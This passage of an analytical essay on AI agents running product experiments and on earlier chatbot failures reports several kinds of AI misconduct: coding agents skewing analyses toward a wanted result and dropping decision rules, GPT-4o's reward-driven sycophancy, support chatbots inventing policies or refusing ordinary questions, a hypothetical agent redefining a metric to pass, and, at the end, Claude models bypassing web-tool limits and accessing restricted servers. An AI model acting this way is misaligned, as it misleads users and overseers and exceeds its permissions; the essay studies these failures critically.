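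Changing an agent's instructions can also change its conclusion while barely changing its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, that share rose only from 15% to 25%.

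Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the decision rule. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated one, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the other instructions, 8 did, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Someone who checked only the numbers would miss the omission. In the sign-up test, for example, a report could correctly give a two-point rise in completion and recommend the new form without mentioning that the plan required three points.

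The evidence on milder hints is mixed. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, telling the agents they held anti-immigration views had little effect on estimates or conclusions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief was enough to push agents towards opposite results on four scientific questions. Their agents each tried 100 analyses and had to report one, which left more room for selection. Agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they saw more of the data.

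Reviewing the finished reports did little to expose this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and a majority of a three-person panel of human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they read. Miao and colleagues say an analysis takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.68.

Better models can still skew an analysis toward the result a user wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) compared fourteen models on simulated hospital data with a known answer. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording were often the ones whose answers shifted most when the wording hinted at a desired outcome. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant finding between 54% and 98% of the time.

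Rates that high are unlikely in an ordinary A/B test, because random assignment and a fixed metric leave an agent fewer choices. A study by He and colleagues came closer to that setting. They built randomised experiments with no true effect, gave eleven models ten rounds to adjust the analysis after seeing results, and asked each model, as a product team would, whether the effect was significant. The reported false-positive rate was 11.1%, compared with an expected 5%. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any outcomes, already gave 7.5%, so the later adjustments explain only part of the excess.

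### Fixing the analysis before the results arrive

Agents sometimes correct their own results for the number of analyses they have tried. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this doesn't work, because the agent also uses the data to decide which analyses to count. One model reported an analysis 2.42 times as often when it was statistically significant, even though the model explicitly tried to limit its search.

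Their own correction relies on rerunning the agent under the same conditions, which isn't possible with a human analyst. They give the agent many subsamples of the data, then divide how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it picks it overall. They multiply the reported p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect, by this ratio. With a ratio of 2.42, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

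The method assumes that the instructions stayed the same. If an experimenter keeps rephrasing the question after seeing answers, as some experimenters at Meta did, the experimenter does part of the search mentally, and nobody can rerun that part.

He and colleagues prevent the problem instead of correcting it afterwards. Their agent receives the experiment's users in batches and must lock its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. It can then use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches. False positives fell to 6.8%, about the same as with no search, and the final estimate still used every user. The rule keeps an agent from choosing an analysis because of its result, but a product manager can still ignore the estimate.

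Some choices, such as what to measure, have to be settled even earlier. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data. A single choice explained up to 95% of the variation in the agents' answers to a question. For trading volume, that choice was whether to count dollars or shares. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. A shop faces a similar choice, since it could reasonably count either orders or revenue.

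Gao and Xiao therefore divide the work among four agents. One lists the possible analysis choices, another rejects the invalid ones before any estimate exists, a third runs the rest, and a fourth must approve the third's work before anyone reads a result. They designed this for published research, where many analyses are defensible and the aim is to see how much the answer depends on which one is used. A product team can use a smaller version in which one agent proposes the test plan, another looks for gaps, and the product manager sets the metric and the decision rule before the test starts. The code that runs the test should record every analysis anyone requests, including those left out of the report.

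## Experiment loops already running in companies

The closest thing to an autonomous product loop runs at the company Kuaishou, where it improves the feed of a short-video app. A recommender system orders the feed by scoring the available videos for each viewer and showing the highest-scoring ones first. Engineers improve the system by changing how it calculates scores and testing each change on live users. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan et al., 2026) describes a group of agents that proposes such changes, writes the code, runs the A/B tests and recommends which changes to keep. In three weeks, the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes that qualified for release to all users.

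### How AgentX runs the loop

AgentX has one agent that proposes changes, one that builds them and one that tests them, plus a fourth part that rewrites the agents' instructions.

The Brainstorm Agent starts from a loose request, such as to increase watch time. It writes down the goal, the parts of the system it may change, what is off limits and what is still unknown. Then it generates ideas in batches, using research papers, records of past experiments, documentation of the company's systems and data on user behaviour. After each batch, it adds rejected and duplicate ideas to a list to avoid, so the next batch doesn't repeat them in other words.

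Each idea gets a score:

score = λ₁O + λ₂B + λ₃F + λ₄H + λ₅E − λ₆R

O is how well the idea fits the goal, B is whether it makes business sense, F is how feasible it is, and H is whether the description is complete enough to build from. R is the risk, which includes repeating an old experiment or changing too much at once. The λs set how much each part counts. E is the strength of the evidence, calculated as a weighted average over the four sources, with weights that depend on the idea. If past experiments support an idea at 0.9 and carry 70% of the weight, and data analysis supports it at 0.4 and carries the other 30%, E is 0.75.

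AgentX adds the parts of its score, whereas RICE multiplies its estimates of benefit. An idea that nobody can build could therefore still rank high in AgentX if it scored well on everything else, so other checks have to filter it out.

One of these checks sorts ideas by readiness. An idea is "ready-to-implement" if it names a specific change and where in the system to make it, and has enough evidence to review. A "probe-first" idea needs some fact checked before anyone writes code, such as whether the data it relies on exist. Ideas in the "moonshot backlog" wait for data or technology that the company doesn't have. Only ready ideas that pass further automatic checks can reach a human reviewer, who approves, revises, defers or rejects them. Lao and colleagues want reviewers to decide which ideas get in rather than repair weak ones.

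The Developing Agent then writes the code. Its most dangerous mistakes cause no error message. An early version could invent a plausible data field, such as a boost for live-stream authors, and the code would still run but read meaningless data. The agent now must look up every field before using it, and it puts each change behind a switch that is off by default.

The Evaluation Agent handles the staged rollout. It can change only settings on an approved list, and each change goes to a small share of traffic for a minimum period before it spreads. If monitoring detects instability, the rollout stops. After the A/B test, the agent gives one of three verdicts: KEEP, EXTEND (if the test needs more time) or DISCARD. A change gets KEEP only if the main metric rises by a minimum amount, the rise is statistically significant and nothing else gets unacceptably worse.

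AgentX combines several business goals into one score, so a small drop in a single guardrail metric doesn't automatically end a test. Severe damage blocks a change. If the damage is moderate, a person reviews the change and can approve it if the gain is large enough. This makes false alarms rarer, but it also allows some harm in exchange for large gains.

The fourth part looks for recurring mistakes in the agents' past work and proposes an edit to one agent's instructions. The system runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and keeps the edit only if the new ones score higher. In one five-round trial, an idea-generating agent's score rose from 75% to 98%. A model gave those scores, and the tasks and marking rules were new in each round, so the rise doesn't show that the later ideas were better for users.

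The agents tested two versions of one change to the feed. The Brainstorm Agent suggested boosting videos that people share, save or replay. In the first test, user watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to rule out chance, and use among 18- to 30-year-olds fell by 0.032%. The Evaluation Agent concluded that the boost was also rewarding clickbait. The second version boosted only videos above a threshold, adjusted the boost to how active the viewer was, and started from a score based on viewing time. Watch time then rose by 0.071%. The clickbait explanation is plausible, but the agents changed three things at once, so the test can't show which one helped.

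### Where the other 364 ideas went

| Stage | Ideas left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 374 | |
| Passed checks and review | 106 | 28% |
| Coded and launched as a live test | 100 | 94% |
| Qualified for full release | 10 | 10% |

Most ideas failed before anyone coded them. Of the 268 rejected ideas, 64.7% failed because they would have changed a setting that another experiment or part of the system already controlled. Another 14.5% needed information about users or videos that the live system didn't supply, 7.5% broke a fixed rule, and 6.4% depended on a feature that was switched off. Only 1.2% failed because the hypothesis was weak or the result was likely to be bad or empty. Lao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the company's infrastructure, not the agents' reasoning.

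The figures don't support that conclusion as well as they seem to. The team recorded only one reason for each rejected idea, the first that applied on a fixed list with setting conflicts at the top and weak hypotheses near the bottom. An idea with both problems was therefore counted only as a setting conflict. Of the 100 ideas that reached live users, 90 failed to qualify for release, and better infrastructure would not have changed that. The 10% success rate is at the low end of the range Dooskin cites for expert-designed changes.

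The conflicts also cast doubt on how far the system can grow. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected ideas failed because they had competed for a shared resource. Lao and colleagues nevertheless expect output to rise almost in line with the number of agent workers, reasoning that no stage makes ideas compete for such a resource.

Eight of the ten successful changes were in the main feed, where they raised time spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561%, an average of about 0.07% each. The other two were in local services and brought in more than 100 million yuan of annualised revenue. Lao and colleagues give no confidence interval for either figure. With 100 live tests, one or two of the ten may be false positives.

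They also compared AgentX with an engineer working in the traditional way:

| Per worker per week | AgentX | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes that qualified for release | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in app time | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that qualified | 2.7% | 5.1% |

AgentX produced 3.7 times the gain in app time, but it did so by making more changes. Dividing the gain by the number of changes suggests that an engineer's successful change added about 0.2% to app time, roughly three times as much as one of AgentX's in the main feed. The comparison also leaves out the hours people spent reviewing the agents' ideas, which could be substantial with 374 ideas in three weeks.

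### Redesigning the models behind the feed

Kuaishou also uses agents for slower work on the AI models that do the scoring. In a separate trial, AgentX reproduced 113 research papers and ran 214 experiments that combined their methods. In 104 of the experiments, the result beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public data. The company tested 22 of them on live users. Five did well, and two qualified for release.

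*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up paper, describes agents that continue from one experiment to the next. A Research Agent writes a proposal, an independent reviewer checks it, and a Model Agent codes and trains the new version over several rounds. The results go back to the Research Agent, which decides what to try next. Yang and colleagues call this process autonomous because nobody has to request each new experiment, but people set the goals and control what reaches users.

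Over about 25 days, 560 of 636 completed experiments (88%) beat the model the company was already using. They were compared on AUC, the probability that a model scores an item someone chose above one they didn't. Many experiments started from an earlier one that had already beaten the company's model, so they could beat it too without improving on their starting point. In the setting with the longest record, only 7 of 77 refinements and 5 of 120 combinations did better than every experiment they were built on.

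Some gains were also no larger than the noise. In one setting, the best of 47 experiments improved AUC by 0.0018, while repeated runs of identical code varied with a standard deviation of 0.0011. The best of 47 runs of unchanged code would typically show a bigger improvement.

The live results were better. Of the five latest changes to go through the company's launch review, one raised watch time by 0.3% to 0.8% while using about 10% less computation, and another raised advertising spending in a target group by 15% to 20%. Yang and colleagues give ranges, not confidence intervals, and they don't say how many other live tests failed in the same period.

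They also tested how well agents choose the next experiment, a task close to planning a roadmap. They replayed records of past experiments and had different methods choose up to 20 each. No method was consistently best. In the largest set of records, choosing at random found a better model on average than letting an agent choose freely. People and agents had already filtered the experiments in those records, so there were fewer bad choices to avoid. Still, the agents' 36 replays took about seven hours and 97.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while random choice needed no model.

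### A/B Agent against the experts

A second Kuaishou system, *A/B Agent*, gives reviewers less to decide. It adjusts how the app ranks videos that sell products. It breaks past experiments into separate strategies and files them in a tree by business area, stage of the ranking process and goal. For a new request, it retrieves strategies from similar situations, and a model writes a new one with specific settings. After each live test, the agent compares the result with earlier versions and plans the next test.

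The comparison uses a formula that adds up the gains in the main metrics and subtracts a penalty for any guardrail that fell:

U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

Each Δ is the change in a metric, which the system shrinks if the measurement is uncertain. The first sum covers the main metrics and the second covers the guardrails. A fall in a guardrail counts against the strategy in proportion to λ, while a rise adds nothing. If λ is small, a large rise in sales can outweigh a fall in a guardrail.

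Before a strategy goes live, automatic rules and human experts check it. The experts may stop it only if it threatens the system as a whole. They don't edit strategies or judge whether the benefits to the product are worthwhile.

The main result compares the agent with human experts on the same task. The experts ran ten rounds in 14 days, and their final strategy raised sales by 2.679% (confidence interval −0.22% to 5.58%). The agent ran five rounds in 8 days, and its final strategy raised sales by 4.829% (confidence interval 2.38% to 7.27%). Each test ran on 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size.

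The agent's strategy very probably raised sales, but the data don't show that it beat the experts'. If these are independent 95% intervals, dividing half the width of each by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 1.48 points for the experts and 1.25 for the agent. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1.48² + 1.25²) ≈ 1.94 points

The difference is 2.15 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +5.9. If the two strategies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

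Choosing the highest of the agent's five results makes the gap look even bigger. The measured increases in sales were 1.1%, 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.3% and 4.8%, with intervals so wide that all five strategies could have had the same effect, about 3.2%. The apparent steady learning could therefore be due to chance. Each test lasted only one or two days, so none could show whether shoppers would keep responding once the change was no longer new.

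The paper also reports gains on all four guardrails, including watch time and sales across the platform, though the interval for each gain includes zero. The test makes a large loss unlikely, but sales in live streams, for example, might have fallen by as much as 0.4%.

The agent finished sooner than the experts because it stopped after five rounds, whereas the experts continued until their results stopped improving. Its rounds took longer on average, at 1.6 days compared with 1.4 for the experts. This was a single contest on a single task.

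*A/B Agent* tested forecasting with a separate model that scored strategies from their written descriptions. The model's overall scores had a correlation of 0.668 with the live results, but the paper doesn't report how many strategies were used to calculate it. Given one strategy that had raised the main metric and one that had lowered it, the model scored the better one higher 87% of the time, far better than the general-purpose models did at picking winning web pages from screenshots. Its task may have been easier, because it was also judging technical soundness. Its average score for correctness was 7.3 for strategies that worked and 3.3 for those that didn't, so it may mostly have recognised broken ones.

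### YouTube and NetEase

Google runs a similar loop on YouTube with much stronger statistics. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that share a journal of everything tried. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the recommendation model, train the revised models and score them on past data. The online agent runs once a day, picks the most promising candidates for live tests and ends tests that are going badly. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

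The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with between one and ten for engineers working by hand. Model costs were about $20,000 over six months, excluding the computers for training and testing. Wang and colleagues list seven changes to one main part of YouTube. Six significantly improved a metric for that part, by between 0.09% and 0.21%, and four of them also significantly improved a metric for YouTube as a whole, by 0.05% or 0.06%. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the past six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the metric for that part.

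These effects are tiny, but the intervals are narrow enough to distinguish them from zero. One change improved the overall metric by 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. The interval for A/B Agent's best strategy was about 80 times as wide.

The agents also needed help to be inventive. Unless they were explicitly told to explore, they made small, safe adjustments, such as changing a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, and without a record of earlier trials they suggested generic improvements.

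At the Chinese games company NetEase, people control more of the process. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents that research and code changes to the feed of a gaming-community app, then test them only on past data. Engineers choose which changes go into live tests, and a launch review meeting decides on full release. The system completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and nine changes had positive results in live tests and reached a launch review.

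Zhang and colleagues found a weakness that could affect any loop that builds on its own successes. Their system adopted a change if it beat the current version by a fixed amount in a single offline run. A useless change could pass by luck and become part of the version that later changes had to build on. Because the system adopted only apparent improvements, its records would show steady progress even if some of the steps were noise. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". The software had an option to require a bigger gain where results were noisy, but it was switched off.

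At NetEase the ratchet mostly wastes effort, because people still decide which changes reach users. If a loop released its own changes, the same mistakes would accumulate in the product. A company can check for this by keeping a small group of users on an old version for several months and comparing them with everyone else.

Other companies are building such systems. Zhang and colleagues mention Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent, which manages advertising experiments that last days or weeks, and PILOT, which leaves statistical decisions and permission checks to fixed code. *EvoRec* (2026) uses four agents to improve a recommendation model and says the process works "without human intervention".

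The four systems with the most detailed accounts divide the work differently:

| System | What the agents do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX (Kuaishou) | Propose, code and test changes on live users, then give a verdict | Which shortlisted ideas go ahead, and whether to excuse harm to a guardrail |
| A/B Agent (Kuaishou) | Write strategies, read live results and plan the next round | Whether a strategy endangers the system |
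| YouTube | Propose and train changes, then start and stop live tests | The initial idea and the response to the final metrics |
| AutoLR (NetEase) | Propose, code and test changes on past data | Which changes go into live tests and which to release |

### Why feeds suit these loops

Recommendation feeds have so many users, each producing data every few seconds, that a team can run dozens of tests at once and still detect an effect of a tenth of a percent. The invoicing firm could run only 13 four-week tests of its sign-up form a year. At AgentX's success rate of one in ten, it would find about one improvement a year, and its agents would have very little to learn from.

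Feedback on a feed is also fast and numerical. People watch a video or skip it, so a test can give a usable result in a day or two. This speed can lead a company to favour what it can measure quickly, such as time in the app, which is not the same as satisfaction. YouTube's agents therefore check their offline scores against slower measures before a change goes further.

The changes are small and easy to undo. Most of AgentX's successes adjusted how the app ranks videos. If one goes wrong, an engineer can turn it off, and the app will use the old formula to choose the next video. Moving a customer's records to a new database or raising a price is harder to undo.

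Companies with mature feeds have also settled much of what the agents would otherwise have to guess. Kuaishou has years of past experiments, a list of settings that agents may change, and a formula for trading one business goal against another. In the sign-up case, the firm had never decided how much revenue it would risk for more trial users, and agents can't complete an experiment loop that depends on such a decision until someone at the firm makes it.

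Suppose a company sells scheduling software to 200 hospitals. Staff at the same hospital need to see the same screens, so the company has to assign whole hospitals to each version, 100 to each. If half of the hospitals use a certain feature every week, a test could reliably detect a rise only if it reached at least about 70%. The most important result is whether hospitals renew their contracts, which may happen only once a year. One large hospital group could account for a fifth of the revenue and distort any average. Changing the screens every two days would also make the software harder for nurses to use, even if each change was an improvement.

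An agent could still help this company by reading support requests, drafting proposals and finding broken steps. But the company would learn more from talking to twenty of its clients than from running an A/B test on all of them.

### Loops without interviews

None of these systems interviews users. They work from behaviour logs, past experiments, code and research papers. YouTube's agents can use survey responses, but only as one of roughly a hundred signals they can combine into a formula. The loops therefore leave out the stage of finding out why people behave as they do.

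In AgentX's work on local services, a separate agent studied the history of a user who worked as a driver and had searched for vehicle prices. It inferred an interest in cars that the app's advertising wasn't serving. AgentX turned suggestions like this into a change that boosted certain adverts for selected users, and advertising revenue from a large group of them rose by 4.7%. Nobody asked the driver whether he wanted to buy a car or was only checking what his own was worth, and the test didn't show which was true.

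## What earlier chatbot failures show

Companies and governments have let chatbots answer the public for years, so chatbot failures are much better documented than the failures of agents at choosing what to build. Three of the best-documented cases involve false statements to customers. In a fourth, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in an A/B test and withdrew it within days.

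### False statements to customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. Its chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

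*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, became well known for rejecting the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

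Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the cause of the wrong answer is unknown. Someone could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answers about refunds with the airline's own refund page.

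The chatbot in New York City's MyCity online service gave worse advice to more people. The city launched it in 2023 to answer business owners' questions and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, as THE CITY (2024) reported. When journalists tested it the next year, some of its answers would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its advice was that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also could not give the correct minimum wage.

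The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, corrected some of them, and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the chatbot as still unreliable and now also refusing reasonable questions. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it only knew about city government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

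The city office in charge claimed that over 95% of the answers were accurate, but it had left some questions out of the total. When the auditors counted every question, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August and rated the answers 70 times, with 50 negative ratings. The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The city put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses, which counts everyone who said nothing as satisfied. People with a complaint are probably more likely to leave a rating, so the auditors' figure may be too high for all users. An agent reporting on its own product could choose either figure, and its arithmetic would be correct.

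Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost taxpayers nearly $600,000, and any business that followed its advice risked a penalty. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by 4 February. A lawyer could have caught the worst answers before launch by asking it perhaps a hundred questions with known legal answers. The team would have needed to ask each question several times, in different words, and repeat the test after every change. The city said it had tested the chatbot in 2023, but the one-page summary it gave the auditors didn't show whether those tests covered wrong or inconsistent answers.

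The third case began in April 2025, when customers of Cursor, the coding-tool company, found that switching between devices logged them out. Some wrote to support and got a reply signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the reply called a limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a chatbot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. By then some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

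The chatbot had apparently filled a gap in its information with a plausible explanation. Cursor could have prevented this by requiring the chatbot to link every statement about policy to an existing policy, and to send the question to a person when no such policy existed. Cursor could also have watched for many customers reporting the same new problem at once.

This kind of error is particularly harmful to a product team because firms also learn about faults through their support chatbots. A customer who believes the logouts are deliberate has no reason to report a bug. If an agent later sorts the support tickets, it may file the complaint under "customers dislike our login policy" and propose a more generous policy, leaving the bug in place. Cursor found out because its customers are programmers who compared their experiences in public.

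Cursor continued to automate support. By December 2025, an AI help desk handled 80% of its employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees are a safer audience than customers because they can ask a colleague whether a policy exists.

### A release that passed its tests

In all three cases, looking up the right answer would have shown that the chatbot was wrong. OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was harder to detect because the company had tested the change and the results were good.

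OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when the chatbot had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. The model wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

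Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process.

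OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective doubts. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback couldn't undo what users had already done with the model's encouragement, and they bore the consequences.

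The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. With hindsight that's clearly right about this release, but it's weaker as a general rule, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Experts can also be poor judges of a change. In Dooskin's study, they did no better than chance at picking the web page that had won a test. But OpenAI's testers had noticed something the metric didn't measure, which is different from trying to predict the metric, and the company should have found out what it was before launching.

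### Why a better experiment would not have helped

Suppose a firm tests a chatbot by the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up. The result has three parts:

measured change = change in helpfulness + change in flattery + chance

A larger test reduces only the sampling error. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of 2,000 rated answers from the old version and 82% of 2,000 from the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.4 to +4.4 points, so a careful team might hesitate to release the new version. With 200,000 ratings for each version and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.2 points. The team can now be confident that the new version gets more thumbs-up, but still can't tell whether its answers are more helpful or just more flattering. If the whole gain came from flattery, the larger test would make the team more confident in a harmful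 release.

The other statistical safeguards have the same limit. Random assignment, a fixed end date and rules against p-hacking would all have shown more reliably whether people preferred this version, and OpenAI's users probably did.

OpenAI's case had a further weakness because the company trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and also included thumbs-up ratings among its A/B test measures. A model that had learned to win approval in ways that didn't help people would therefore do well on the test too. The agents that improve video feeds can have the same problem whenever they choose changes to raise watch time and then judge them by watch time.

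The remedy is to track a measure that the change wasn't designed to improve. OpenAI could have written a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes a plainly bad idea, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and counted how often each version approved. With a limit on approvals fixed in advance, this count would have been a guardrail metric. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

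OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. OpenAI acknowledges that a sycophancy evaluation only catches a fault the company already knows about. To find an unknown fault, somebody has to use the product without knowing what to look for, or ask users open questions about it. The feed systems at Kuaishou, YouTube and NetEase don't include user interviews, so they offer few ways to discover that their metric is wrong.

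### Support agents in 2026

Support agents are now much better than the ones that embarrassed New York and Cursor. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. One answers customers who ask where their new card is.

The first version of this agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could look up the delivery record, follow a step-by-step procedure based on the one staff use, and send a replacement card. When a task needs data from two systems, ordinary code combines the data, so the model can't query the systems in the wrong order. The agent may confirm an action only after the system reports success. It passes the conversation to a person if it can't retrieve the data, its procedures don't cover the situation,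 or its confidence in its answer is low.

These rules address what went wrong at Cursor. An agent with the real delivery record is less likely to make up a reason for a delay, and it can pass on questions it can't answer. The bank also limits the damage from a bad version by first releasing each new version to between 1% and 5% of traffic.

Nubank asked customers right after the conversation how likely they were to recommend the service, and measured satisfaction with a score based on their answers. All figures below are in percentage points.

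| What the agent helps with | Satisfaction compared with expert staff | Change in satisfaction | Change in cases resolved without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a card | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Understanding a product | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Finding a new card | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Overdue debts | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

Satisfaction rose for all five agents, but comparing them with staff probably makes them look better than they are. The agents hand over the conversations they can't manage, so staff are likely to get harder cases and more annoyed customers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a firm can raise its agent's satisfaction score by transferring difficult customers. The card-delivery agent also resolved far more cases by itself, so it didn't succeed that way.

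More seriously, satisfaction measured right after a conversation has the same weakness as a thumbs-up. A customer who is told on Monday that his card will arrive on Tuesday may give top marks that day, whether or not the card has been sent. Nubank therefore also uses AI judges to check conversations for specific faults. On the four checks with published accuracy, the judges matched the majority vote of three analysts between 73% and 89% of the time. Accuracy was lowest on the check of how the agent handled delivery data, which is the most relevant to a false promise. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the agents told customers something untrue.

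Nubank also does not let its agents make irrevocable decisions about credit, debts or limits, and customers can contest an outcome.

### How reliable the best models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, measures how consistently current models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly four times in a row, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

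| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on one attempt, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. The cheaper models in the last two rows matter because a firm with thousands of conversations a day may well choose one of them. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score on maths and symbol tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%.

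These figures make current models look less reliable than they are on ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Four people each tried one question from every group, without tools, and got 91% right. The researchers didn't ask people to answer each question 16 times, so there is no human score for consistency.

The pattern of errors is more useful to a product team than the scores. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. It is right 97.8% of the time and gets all 16 answers right in 92% of groups, compared with the roughly 70% expected if its errors were random. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Comparing two runs of an agent will therefore miss many of its errors,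 as it did in Dooskin's tests.

Visual mistakes, including miscounted objects and misjudged positions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. An agent that works from screenshots could report that a button is missing when a banner partly covers it. Another 8% came from accepting a false premise or answering the familiar version of a question, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed the key condition. The invented login policy at Cursor looks like a similar mistake, since many software companies do limit the number of devices a customer can use. Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools. An agent that can look things up might avoid some of these errors, but a longer task gives it more chances to make mistakes.

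An agent that could answer all of Google's easy questions correctly might still cheat at its task. If asked to raise the completion rate of a sign-up form, for example, it could change what the log counts as a completed form. A firm needs to test separately for this kind of cheating before it lets an agent grade an experiment.

### Unintended actions on real websites

A support chatbot can mislead a customer, but an agent with a browser can also affect people who have never heard of the firm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites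 belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

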